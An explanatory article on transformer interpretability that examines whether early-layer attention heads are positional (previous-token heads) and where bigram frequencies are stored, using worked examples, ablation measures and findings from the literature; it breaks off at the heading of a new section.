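# Positional attention patterns and stored next-token frequencies in early transformer layers

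## Tokens, attention heads and next-token frequencies

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often around 50,000. The network is a stack of layers with the same structure but different weights, which training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of text. Researchers have reported two regularities in the early layers. Many attention heads there, the units that carry information from one position in the text to another, take it from a fixed distance back, whatever the words are. The early layers also store statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. Both findings concern the same few layers and involve neighbouring tokens, so evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other.

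### One sentence through one layer

Suppose each word in the sentence "i want to eat chinese food" is one token, and the model has read as far as "eat". The correct prediction is then "chinese".

Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its embedding, and the model first looks up the embedding for each of the four words so far. In Pythia-1b, a 16-layer open model common in this research, each embedding has 2,048 numbers. It is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one layer adds available to later layers, unless some component cancels it.

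Attention comes next. A head turns the vector at "eat" into a query and the vector at each visible position into a key, using two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K. "Visible" means "i", "want", "to" and "eat" itself, because the model has no access to later words. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's width d, and passes the scores through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

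attention from "eat" to position j = softmax over j of [ (x_eat W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d ]

Here x is the residual stream vector at a position. The matrices that produce the attention pattern form the QK circuit. For example, the pattern might be 0.02 on "i", 0.03 on "want", 0.90 on "to" and 0.05 on "eat".

So far the head has only picked out positions. What it writes depends on two other matrices, W_V and W_O, whose product is the OV circuit:

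what the head adds at "eat" = sum over j of [ attention to j × x_j W_V W_O ]

With these numbers, the head adds 0.90 times the OV circuit's output for "to", plus small fractions of its outputs for the other three words. A layer has several heads (eight in Pythia-1b) that work in parallel. Programmers usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head adding its own output to the stream separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single head does.

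The MLP layer then multiplies the vector at "eat" by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce a vector that is added back to the stream. The intermediate numbers are its neurons, and Pythia-1b has 8,192 per layer. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so any information about "to" that it uses at "eat" must have arrived through a head.

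After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at "eat" into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since every component only ever added to the stream, the logits are themselves a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write that sum out: one term per head, one per MLP layer, and one for the original embedding, which reaches the unembedding through no layer at all. This last route is the direct path. (Real models also rescale the vector before each block. Analysts usually fold most of that step into the neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a constant.)

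This account has not yet explained how the first layer can detect that "to" comes just before "eat". With learned position embeddings, the model has a trained vector for each slot in the text. It computes queries and keys from both this vector and the token's own, so the query at slot 4 can match the key at slot 3 whatever words fill them. RoPE instead rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) states formally that position then affects attention only through the difference between the two slots. This difference is the offset. From "eat", "to" is at offset 1 and "eat" itself is at offset 0. A head whose pattern depends mainly on offset is a positional head, and one that attends mainly at offset 1, like the head in the example, is a previous-token head.

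### Counting which token follows which

The statistics in the second finding are much older than transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate them with 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. A unigram frequency is how often a word occurs. A bigram frequency is how often it follows a particular word, and dividing that count by the first word's own count gives a probability:

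P(want | i) = count of "i want" / count of "i" = 827 / 2,533 ≈ 0.33

The same division for each step of the example sentence gives this:

| Current word | Times it occurs | Next word | Times it follows | Bigram probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 2,533 | want | 827 | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| want | 927 | to | 608 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| to | 2,417 | eat | 686 | 0.28 | 1.26 |
| eat | 746 | chinese | 16 | 0.021 | 3.84 |
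| chinese | 158 | food | 82 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The last column is the surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the word that actually came next. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. The loss that a language model is trained to minimize is the average surprisal over the training text, and learning bigram frequencies is an easy way to lower it. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, call bigram predictions arguably the simplest nontrivial next-token predictions, and they compare a network with a bigram table by correlating their surprisals token by token.

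A bigram table predicts the next word from the current word alone. In the "eat" row for the Berkeley corpus, "lunch" has a count of 42 and "chinese" has a count of 16, so the table ranks "lunch" above "chinese" after every "eat", even in a sentence about dumplings.

A table like this can affect a model's predictions in two ways. Training can fix in the weights that "lunch" often follows "eat", which is a stored bigram. A model can also count word pairs in the text it is reading, such as a menu in which "dumplings" always follows "eat". This is an in-context bigram, and its frequency need not be in the weights. The claim about early layers is about stored bigrams.

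### Where a head looks and what the weights store

The claim about fixed offsets concerns QK circuits. The claim about stored frequencies could be true of any weights between the input and the logits: an OV circuit, an MLP layer, the embedding and unembedding matrices, or several of these together.

Even for a single head, where it attends is a separate question from what it writes. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. In the attention-only models they study, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and everything the heads contribute beyond the recorded patterns comes from their OV circuits. Replacing the OV weights while keeping the patterns fixed would change what the heads write but not where they attend.

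The word "previous" can cause confusion. Textbooks say that a bigram model predicts a word from the previous word, meaning the one before the word being predicted. In a transformer, that is the *current* token. When the model predicts "chinese" in "to eat chinese", the bigram prediction depends only on "eat", which is already in the residual stream at the position where the prediction happens. A previous-token head at "eat" fetches "to", which the bigram prediction doesn't use. Chang and Bergen also note, in interpreting their results, that a bigram prediction doesn't require attention to earlier tokens.

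A unigram prediction requires no input token, since a constant added to the logits is enough. A bigram prediction requires only the current token, so a network with no layers can make it. Elhage and colleagues show that such a network, which has only an embedding and an unembedding matrix, can at best approximate the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. Earlier tokens first become useful with trigrams. For example, the probability of "chinese" after "to eat" depends on both words, so something has to carry information about "to" to the position of "eat". A previous-token head is therefore useful mainly for going beyond bigrams.

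The attention weights are another reason to doubt that such a head stores next-token frequencies. The OV circuit's output for "eat" is scaled by the attention on "eat", which was 0.05 in the example. Even if the OV circuit held a perfect bigram table, the "eat" row would be scaled down to a twentieth before it reached the residual stream. The row for "to" is weighted by 0.90, and it could usefully store how often "chinese" appears two places after "to". That is also a stored frequency, but of a different pair (Elhage and colleagues discuss such combinations as skip-trigrams). A head has to attend to its own position to store bigrams effectively.

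It is easy to construct an attention head that attends by position without storing next-token frequencies. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) describes a two-layer attention-only transformer that computes bigram frequencies from its input sequence. The first-layer head puts all its attention on the previous token and stores no frequencies. The second layer uses what the first has copied to count which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the current token. A proof in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) also separates these functions. To imitate an n-gram model, which predicts from the last n−1 symbols, a single layer uses n−1 heads, each of which only identifies the symbol at one fixed position. A separate part of the construction produces the conditional probability. Both are existence proofs, so they are little evidence of what training produces.

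The reverse case, storage without fixed-offset attention, has some support from training on real text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) studies two-layer attention-only models trained on part of the Pile, a large text collection, and divides their training into stages identified in earlier work. The models learn bigrams in the first stage but develop previous-token heads only in the third, so for a while they have the frequencies without the heads. The order alone does not show where the frequencies are stored, which could be in the direct path or in OV circuits.

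A single head could also store part of the bigram table without being positional, if its attention pattern depends on the words. For example, it could attend to the current token when that token is a verb like "eat" and far back otherwise, with an OV circuit that makes "lunch" and "chinese" more likely after "eat".

Attention heads are positional to varying degrees. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) scores each of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on how far its attention follows position and how far it follows content, and content predominates across the model as a whole. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into a dozen named operations, excluding attention to "sinks", tokens such as the marker that opens a text. For the median head, the best-fitting operation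 accounted for under a quarter of the remaining attention. A head that attends only to the previous token is therefore an idealisation in a model of that size, and any count of positional heads depends on where the researcher sets the threshold.

### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

A pattern or a weight matrix shows what a component could contribute. To find out whether the model depends on that component, researchers use ablation, which means removing or replacing the component's output and measuring what changes. Ferrando and colleagues describe several versions. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resampling uses its output on another input. The later layers may never have received a vector of zeros in training, in which case part of the damage from zero ablation comes from the unfamiliar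 input.

A component is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it removes the behaviour. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour, which the literature tests in more than one way. Chang and Bergen ask whether the component produces the behaviour on its own or when added to a minimal network that is already well understood. They point out that neither property implies the other. If only one component performs a step of a longer computation, it is necessary but not sufficient. One of two redundant copies is sufficient but not necessary. Bigrams may be stored redundantly. If the direct path and an MLP layer both raise the probability of "to" after "want", removing either may change very little, and a researcher who ablates them one at a time could conclude that neither stores the bigram.

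Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, turn both ideas into numbers. Their behaviour is verb agreement: after "The key to the cabinet" a model should prefer "is" to "are". They take the average difference in log probability between the right and the wrong verb, call it the gap G, and define

necessity = (G − G after mean ablation) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after swapping) / (G − G on the other sentence)

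"Swapping" means giving the component the output it would have had on "The keys to the cabinet". In the fully trained Pythia-1b, G is 3.48, so a component whose ablation left a gap of 0.87 would be 75% necessary. This sufficiency test is weaker than Chang and Bergen's because it leaves the rest of the network in place, which may produce much of the effect. Chang and Bergen set the other weights to zero because a component inside a full model may rely on features that other parts have prepared. Their stricter test seems better for finding where bigrams are stored, because a head that merely passes on another component's prediction could still do well when swapped.

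Evidence that a component is necessary is also limited, because removing almost any sizeable part of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each ablation with the ablation of a random set of components, matched in number and type. Even with that control, a necessary component may not be special to a task. They extracted sets of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. With one of their two extraction methods, ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the sets for other tasks; with the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. So if predictions get worse when a previous-token head is removed, the head matters for something, but a separate measurement is needed to tell whether bigram predictions in particular got worse.

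### What counts as an early layer

"Early" has no agreed cut-off, but a workable convention is the first quarter of a model's layers, with a minimum of one. This means the first layer in a model with two or four layers, the first three in a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 small, and the first eight in a 32-layer model such as Mistral-7B. Larger models do not always have more layers. For example, Pythia-1b has 16, fewer than the 24 in the smaller Pythia-410m. Layer numbering also varies, and many papers call the first layer "layer 0".

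The first layer's heads take only token embeddings and positions as input, so multiplying out their weights gives a table from tokens to attention scores or logits. From the second layer on, the vector at "eat" already contains whatever the first layer's heads copied there, perhaps including "to". A second-layer head that attends only to its own position may therefore be using information from two words, so what looks like a bigram frequency in its output may not be one. This affects half of a two-layer model and seven of the eight layers that count as early in a 32-layer model.

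## What one layer of attention can store in theory

A head in the second layer or later may receive a vector that already mixes several words. This doesn't happen in a model with one layer or none. If such a model also has no MLP layers, its logits are simple enough to write out in full as a sum of tables. Elhage and colleagues did this for small attention-only models they had trained, and their equations show where such a model could store next-token frequencies.

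### The table in a model with no layers

Write W_E for the embedding matrix, with one row per token, and W_U for the unembedding matrix, with one column per token. With no layers between them, the model computes

logits after token b = row b of W_E W_U

The product of W_E and W_U is a table with a row for every current token and a column for every next token. Training pushes row b towards the bigram log-probabilities, log P(c | b), up to a constant added to the whole row, which doesn't affect the predictions. The fit is only approximate because, with GPT-2 small's embedding size of 768, the two matrices together contain about 77 million numbers, whereas a full table for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries.

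This product is the direct path, which every transformer contains. In a larger model, other components also predict part of the bigram table, and Elhage and colleagues describe the direct path as a kind of remainder. It often covers pairs that no general grammatical rule explains, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does, limits what the direct path can store. It makes the path's table of next-token scores nearly symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack" gets about the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". Some other component has to store the order of the two words.

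### Adding a layer of attention

A head opens a second route from tokens to logits, which runs through the embedding, the OV circuit and the unembedding. Multiplying these together gives another table of the same shape:

OV table of a head = W_E W_V W_O W_U

Its row for "cats" lists what the head would add to each next-token logit if it put all its attention on "cats". The logits at position i are then

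row of W_E W_U for the token at i + sum over heads and positions j of [ attention from i to j × row of the head's OV table for the token at j ]

Position enters only through the attention weights. The OV row for "cats" is the same wherever "cats" stands in the text.

Suppose the whole vocabulary is "cats", "eat", "fish" and "lunch", and the text so far is "cats eat". The model has one head, which puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. (Elhage and colleagues show a head in a trained one-layer model that attends to either the present or the previous token.) Let the weights, invented for this example, give these rows, with the four next tokens in the order above:

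- direct path, row "eat": 0, −1, 1, 2
- OV table, row "cats": −1, 0, 2, −1
- OV table, row "eat": 1, 1, −1, −1

| Next token | Direct path | 0.8 × row "cats" | 0.2 × row "eat" | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.04 |
| eat | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.03 |
| fish | 1 | +1.6 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| lunch | 2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.18 |

With the direct path alone, "lunch" would have a probability of 0.64 and "fish" 0.24. The head makes "fish" more likely than "lunch", almost entirely by adding 1.6 to "fish". That number reflects how often "fish" comes two places after "cats", which is not a bigram frequency.

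The 0.2 column depends only on the current token, so it is part of the bigram prediction, which it makes worse here. The OV row for "eat" mostly affects predictions made when "eat" is the previous token. By then the food has usually already appeared, so the row lowers both foods. But the head also applies this row, at a fifth of its strength, when "eat" is the current token and a food is the most likely continuation. Training could compensate by storing 1.2 and 2.2 for the two foods in the direct path. The model's actual bigram table is therefore the sum of the two columns, and reading only one of them gives a slightly wrong table.

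When a head attends only to the current token, its OV table and the direct path always add together, so moving any amount from one to the other leaves every prediction unchanged. No one can tell from the predictions alone how the bigrams are split between the two. Elhage and colleagues warn of the same problem between heads, where one head may have a weight of zero for some pair because another attends to the same token and supplies that pair's contribution.

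### Skip-trigrams and the wrong combinations they raise

Only a few heads in these one-layer models are mainly positional. In the rest, attention depends on the tokens, and the QK circuit also multiplies out into a token-to-token table, which gives the score between the current token and each possible earlier one. Together, the QK and OV tables link three tokens: an earlier token a, at any distance back, the current token b and the next token c. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a skip-trigram and write it "a … b c". One of their examples is "keep … in mind". Another is "Israel … K nes", where "K" and "nes" are pieces of "Knesset", which the tokenizer splits.

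The two tables have only the earlier token in common. In effect, the head represents a function of three tokens as a product of two functions of two tokens:

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

This causes systematic errors. Suppose that "in" and "at" each put half of a head's attention on an earlier "keep", and that the OV row for "keep" adds 4 to both "mind" and "bay". The head then raises both words by 2 after either "keep … in" or "keep … at", so it wrongly promotes "bay" after the first and "mind" after the second. The direct path can offset some of this, since "bay" rarely follows "in" and so has a low bigram score there, and a second head could handle one of the phrases separately. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models. They think sharing one row between the two phrases probably still helps the model overall.

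A strictly positional head is even less flexible because its attention doesn't depend on the current token. The factor f₁ becomes a constant, leaving only f₂(a, c). If a head at offset 1 raises the score of "fish" after "cats eat", it must raise it by the same amount after "cats and" or "cats under". A one-layer attention-only model whose heads are all positional therefore scores a three-word sequence by adding scores for pairs of words, and cannot store a fact about the three words together.

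In most of the OV tables that Elhage and colleagues examined, attending to a token mainly raises the logit of that same token, so the head copies the token, which is simpler than recording its successors. They detected copying from the eigenvalues of the OV table, since a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were significantly copying. They call the measure imperfect, though it agreed with their inspection of the weights.

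Copying heads attend back to tokens that could plausibly come next. For example, a copying head at "eat" might attend to an earlier "lunch" and raise the logit for "lunch" as the next token. The QK table then stores the fact that "lunch" can follow "eat", so anyone who searched only OV circuits for stored bigrams would miss it.

Longer patterns of this sort appear in two-layer models. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* finds a head in each layer that learns skip patterns for matching brackets, where an opening bracket much earlier in the text makes a closing bracket more likely.

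### Sixty-four dimensions for 50,000 tokens

In each attention head of GPT-2 small, the W_V matrix compresses a vector of 768 numbers into 64, and W_O expands the result to 768. All the information the head moves from one position to another passes through those 64 numbers.

As a result, the OV table has a rank of at most 64, so each of its 50,000 rows is a weighted mixture of the same 64 patterns. A bigram table with no regularities could need as many patterns as it has rows, but real language has many regularities. For example, "the", "a" and "my" all tend to precede nouns, so one pattern can capture much of what follows all three. A pair like "Barack" and "Obama" shares little with other pairs, so storing it takes up limited capacity that other pairs also need.

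The limit restricts how accurately a head can reproduce the whole table, but a head can still store more than 64 associations. Even in two dimensions, all 50,000 tokens could be placed around a circle so that each had its largest dot product with itself, although its neighbours would score almost the same. With 64 dimensions, the gaps between scores can be far wider. Given suitable embeddings, a head could therefore favour the right successor for many tokens and still get the rest of their next-token distributions badly wrong.

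One might expect several heads together to make up the shortfall. For bigrams, they can't add any rank. If each head puts a fixed share of its attention on the current token, the complete bigram table is

W_E ( I + sum over heads of [ share × W_V W_O ] ) W_U

where I is the identity matrix and stands for the direct path. The product still passes through 768 numbers, so its rank is at most 768, which the direct path can reach without any heads. In an attention-only model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, heads that attend to the current token thus add nothing to the bigram table that the direct path couldn't have held. Where the two matrices are the same, as in GPT-2, such heads are more useful, because they can break the symmetry. Since only heads can supply earlier tokens, one would expect a small model to spend most of its heads on those.

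### An exact n-gram model built by hand

Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, prove that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that gives every string exactly the same probability. They allow vectors as large as the construction needs, which removes the rank limit, and they replace the softmax with hard attention, where a head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position.

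Their main construction has the same single layer of n−1 heads as the proof in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*. The heads attend at offsets 0 to n−2, counting back from the current token. A bigram model needs only the head at offset 0, and a trigram model also needs the head at offset 1. For the trigram history "to eat", the steps are as follows.

1. **Finding the position.** Slot t in the text has a pair of numbers, (√(1/t), √(1 − 1/t)), which form a vector of length 1. The query at slot t is this pair. In the head for offset k, the key at slot j is the pair that belongs to slot j + k. Two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 1 only if they are identical, so the score is highest where j = t − k.
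2. **Copying the token.** The head copies the identity of the token it finds as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. One head writes "eat" and the other writes "to".
3. **Combining the tokens.** An MLP has one neuron for every possible history. The neuron for "to eat" adds the entries for "to" at offset 1 and "eat" at offset 0, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero. It gives 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise.
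4. **Looking up the probabilities.** The output matrix has one column per history, which contains the logarithms of the next-token probabilities. Multiplying it by the MLP's output picks out the column for "to eat".

The frequencies are all stored in the output matrix rather than in the heads. The MLP selects which column to read. Its neurons respond to whole combinations of words, so it also removes the error in the "keep … in bay" example.

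The first step relies heavily on hard attention because neighboring slots get nearly equal scores. At slot 5, the head for offset 1 gives slot 4 a score of 1.000, slot 5 a score of 0.999, and slot 3 a score of 0.998, so a softmax would spread the attention almost evenly. Svete and Cotterell also prove a version with sparsemax, a smoother alternative that can still assign a weight of exactly zero, but it requires position encodings that grow without limit. They treat the ordinary softmax separately and conjecture that it can approximate models whose strings have a finite average length.

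The construction is also enormous. With 50,000 tokens, the MLP output for a trigram model has 2.5 billion entries, one for each history, and for a 4-gram model it has 125 trillion. One could compress the output matrix to a lower rank, but Svete and Cotterell note that this might require much more precise numbers.

They give two other constructions for the same n-gram model. One has a single head in each of n−1 layers, and each head fetches from the previous position and passes the growing history along. The other has only one layer with one head, and uses a more elaborate MLP to separate the words. They conclude that there is no canonical way to tell whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model from individual components, such as the positions its heads attend to. This counts against treating a set of heads at offsets 0, 1 and 2 as a reliable sign of a stored 4-gram table, or their absence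 as proof that there isn't one.

Svete and Cotterell don't suggest that training produces any of these constructions. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) points out that most heads in trained models pick up semantic information, whereas every head in the construction ignores the words.

### What gradient descent stores first

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) work out which corpus statistics each weight matrix stores after the first steps of gradient descent. Their attention-only model represents tokens as one-hot vectors, so every weight matrix is as wide as the vocabulary and has no rank limit. Each layer has a single attention matrix for token pairs and a separate learned preference for each offset. The weights start at or near zero, and each training step uses the whole training set.

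The first step is easy to follow. With all weights at zero, the model gives every next token the same probability, 1/|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The gradient for the output matrix compares this with the tokens that really came next, and one step leaves the matrix proportional to

B(i, j) = P(i) × P(j | i) − P(i) / |V|

This is a bigram table, though it differs from the table of logarithms that minimizes the loss. If "red" makes up 1% of the text and "ball" follows it 10% of the time, the entry for "red ball" is about 0.001. A word ten times rarer than "red", with an equally predictable successor, gets an entry ten times smaller. At this stage the model has learned common bigrams well before rare ones.

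Im and colleagues build the other weights from B and two more statistics. The interchangeability table, BᵀB, links tokens that tend to follow the same words. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, it links "they" with "she" and "happy" with "sad". The context table records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text, and it links "fish" with "pond" and "lake". These combine as follows:

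| Weights | Leading term | Size of the leading term |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | bigram table | η |
| Value matrices | context table combined with bigram table | η² |
| Attention between token pairs | all three statistics, scored by token pair | η⁴ |
| Preference for each offset | all three statistics, scored by offset | η⁴ |

Here η is the learning rate, which is small, so each higher power is much smaller. The order follows from the chain rule. The gradient for a value matrix has the output matrix as a factor, and the gradient for attention has both the output and the value matrices as factors. If training starts from zero, the value matrices therefore stay at zero through the first step and the attention weights through the first two. This agrees with the results in the report on specialised heads, where two-layer models learn bigrams before previous-token heads and behave for a time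 like models with no layers, then like models with one.

In this account, the output matrix stores the bigram frequencies, and the direct path uses them. A head that attends to "pond" raises the scores of "fish" and words that can replace it, based on association at a distance rather than on which words immediately follow "pond". The leading terms are the same in every layer, so the theory gives no reason to expect stored bigrams in early layers in particular.

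The proof covers a very short stretch of training. Im and colleagues tested the theory on a three-layer model with sequences of 200 tokens, the 3,000 most common words in TinyStories and a learning rate of 0.005. For those settings, the bound in their theorem is five steps, while the experiment ran for 100 epochs, or about 3,200 steps, in batches of 2,048 sequences.

The match was measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. With the small learning rate, the similarity never fell below 0.998 for the output matrix or 0.999 for the value and attention matrices. With a learning rate ten times larger, it stayed at or above 0.9 for every matrix for 30 epochs and above 0.7 for all 100. After 100 epochs, the loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35. This model was still a poor predictor,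 since a loss of 5.35 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 210 words.

The model may not rely on the part of a matrix that matches the theory, even when the match is close. Im and colleagues removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the model with the larger learning rate. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, slightly worse than uniform guessing. Removing it from a single layer's value matrix gave losses between 6.19 and 6.53. Removing it from the token-pair attention weights gave losses of at most 5.36, so their predicted component makes almost no difference at this stage.

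Their second test used Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer open model with several heads per layer and MLP layers. Its weights are not indexed by token, so they fed in each token of the vocabulary by itself and compared the similarities between tokens with those the theory predicts. They report that early in training, the token representations agreed very strongly with the predictions at all layers, as did the attention weights at all layers except the first. Later in training, the model drifted away from the predictions, starting with the earlier layers.

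This test is much looser than the first. It compares similarities between tokens instead of the weights themselves, and it covers the value and attention terms but not the bigram term in the output matrix. The test also ran each token alone, so every head could attend only to that token's position, and the results provide little evidence about what heads retrieve from other offsets.

### Where MLP layers change the picture

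In Pythia-1.4B, Im and colleagues also repeated the comparison without each layer's MLP output. The token similarities hardly changed except in the first layer, where the MLP seems to supply the structure that the theory assigns to the value matrices. They hypothesize that, early in training, MLP layers play a role similar to that of the value matrices. If so, a model with MLPs may use one to store a statistic that an attention-only model stores in its heads.

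*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) works out the algebra for a one-layer model trained on TinyStories. Its MLP is bilinear, which makes it easy to analyse because it multiplies pairs of inputs. The current token interacts with itself in the MLP, and the result adds to the bigram prediction, so the direct path alone is an incomplete bigram table. The MLP also contributes to skip-trigrams, because an earlier token that arrives through an attention head can interact with the current token. Among the patterns that predict a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one head involved a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon.

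Ordinary MLP layers have a non-linear function in the middle, so they can't be multiplied out into a table. According to Elhage and colleagues, they hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and less than a third of the model can be understood without them because many attention heads interact with them. The algebra of attention-only models shows that heads have room for some next-token frequencies, but it doesn't show how many a trained model with MLP layers stores there. Finding that out requires measurements, such as the share of bigram-producing weights that lie in attention, or training runs on artificial data with chosen frequencies.

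## Finding positional heads and testing them by ablation

Researchers can record every head's attention pattern while a trained model processes text, even when MLP layers make the model's weights hard to multiply out. Averaging these patterns by the distance between tokens shows which heads are positional. To find out what those heads contribute to the predictions, researchers have to ablate either the heads or the weights that control where they attend.

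### Averaging attention by offset

Write A(i, j) for the attention that a head gives from position i to position j. For each offset k, the researcher averages over the positions in many texts:

mean attention at offset k = average over i of A(i, i − k)

Positions with fewer than k tokens before them don't count. Repeating this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives a profile of the head, and the value at k = 1 is its previous-token score. For example, if a head's attention weights in "i want to eat" are 0.7 from "want" to "i", 0.8 from "to" to "want" and 0.9 from "eat" to "to", its previous-token score on this text is 0.8.

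Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply the score to a small four-layer model they trained at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The clearest previous-token head is the second head of the second layer, which they call L1H1 because they count from zero. On average, it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Many other heads, some in the same layer, also have substantial scores.

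A head whose attention to the previous token averages 0.6 might give that token 0.6 at every position, or it might give 1.0 at three positions out of five and 0 at the other two, depending on the words. Only the first pattern is strictly positional, so the spread of the values matters as well as their mean.

In natural text, a head that attends to particular words can look positional because neighbouring words are related. For example, a head that attends from nouns to their articles will often attend one token back, because "the" often comes right before the noun. In the Goodfire model, L1H3 and, more weakly, L1H5 attend from verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there". This looks like previous-token attention in "it is", but the same heads sometimes attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

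To keep the content of tokens from raising the score, researchers compute the same score on sequences of random tokens, where the previous token is no more likely than any other to be an article, a subject or the first half of a word. Bushnaq and colleagues, who credit this test to Wang and colleagues (2022), ran it alongside the ordinary measurement, and L1H1 stood out in both.

A high score on random tokens is good evidence that a head can attend by position alone. It is weaker evidence of how the head behaves on ordinary text, where words that the head responds to may shift its attention to other positions. A low score is harder to interpret, since random sequences are unlike anything the model saw in training, and heads from the second layer on also receive the first layer's output on those sequences.

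### BERT, translation models and shuffled text

Positional heads became a familiar finding in 2019 through studies of two kinds of model that differ from today's chatbots. Clark and colleagues examined BERT, which fills in missing words and can attend to both sides of each position. Bushnaq and colleagues cite that study among their sources for the term "previous-token head". Voita and colleagues studied translation models, and later researchers cite them for the observation that transformers commonly have heads that attend to neighbouring positions. Their paper also gives an ablation result in its title, *Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting, the Rest Can Be Pruned*. Ferrando and colleagues summarize that year's work as showing that removing even a significant fraction of a model's heads may not hurt its performance on practical tasks.

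These models learned from text in its normal order, where word pairs and positions are correlated. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when training breaks that link. It compares versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that another team had trained. One was trained on sentences with the words in random order, and another had no position embeddings. For every head and token, the researchers found the offset of the token that received the most attention, then counted how often each offset occurred over 100 sentences.

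The model trained on shuffled words tended to favour adjacent tokens, even in its first layer, while the model without position embeddings spread its attention more evenly. Adjacent tokens were often still informative after shuffling, because the shuffling moved whole words before the tokenizer split them. The pieces of "Knesset", for example, would have stayed together and in order. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

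Ravishankar and colleagues then trained small models with one head per layer to see how little order information a model needs to learn the distance between positions. When they shuffled tokens across the whole corpus and kept only the sentence lengths, the position embeddings were uncorrelated with one another, so the model had not learned distance. When word frequencies differed between short and long sentences, the embeddings were somewhat correlated, even though the order within each sentence was still random.

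For the question of storage, the shuffled RoBERTa is suggestive. Training removed most of the natural frequencies with which one word follows another, and attention to neighbours survived. It isn't a clean separation, because the pairs of tokens inside a word are bigrams too, and the model could have learned those. Counting only the most-attended token also exaggerates how positional a head is. A head that gives 0.2 to its neighbour and 0.01 to each of 80 other tokens counts the same as one that gives its neighbour everything. (Ravishankar and colleagues point out this limitation and plot the full distributions separately.)

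### Attention sinks

A head's softmax attention weights always sum to one, so it must attend to something. When the text contains no relevant information for the head, it can attend to a token whose value vector has almost no effect on the residual stream. This token is called an attention sink, and it is often the beginning-of-sequence token.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* measures how common this is in Mistral-7B. The sinks are the opening marker, the first 64 positions of each stretch of text, newlines, and any other token that receives more than 5% of the attention in the stretch. Together they receive 60% of all attention. At layer 2, the residual stream vector of the opening marker is 614 times as long as that of the median token, and the vector of the first newline is 712 times as long.

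An experiment supports the view that sinks switch a head off. Spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more harm than setting the head's whole output to zero, in both of the layers tested (0 and 8). If that attention were just wasted, moving it should have done little harm. Heads differ greatly in how often they are idle, meaning that at least 90% of their attention goes to sinks. A quarter of heads are idle on more than 22.6% of tokens, and another quarter on fewer than 0.4%.

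Attention sinks complicate the previous-token score. If a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the opening marker, 0.32 to the previous token and 0.08 to everything else, its raw score is 0.32. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the rest to sum to one raises the score to 0.80. The rescaled score describes what the head does when it is active, while the raw score is closer to how much it moves into the residual stream. Near the start of a text, the previous token may be a sink, which inflates the raw score there.

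### A census of Mistral-7B

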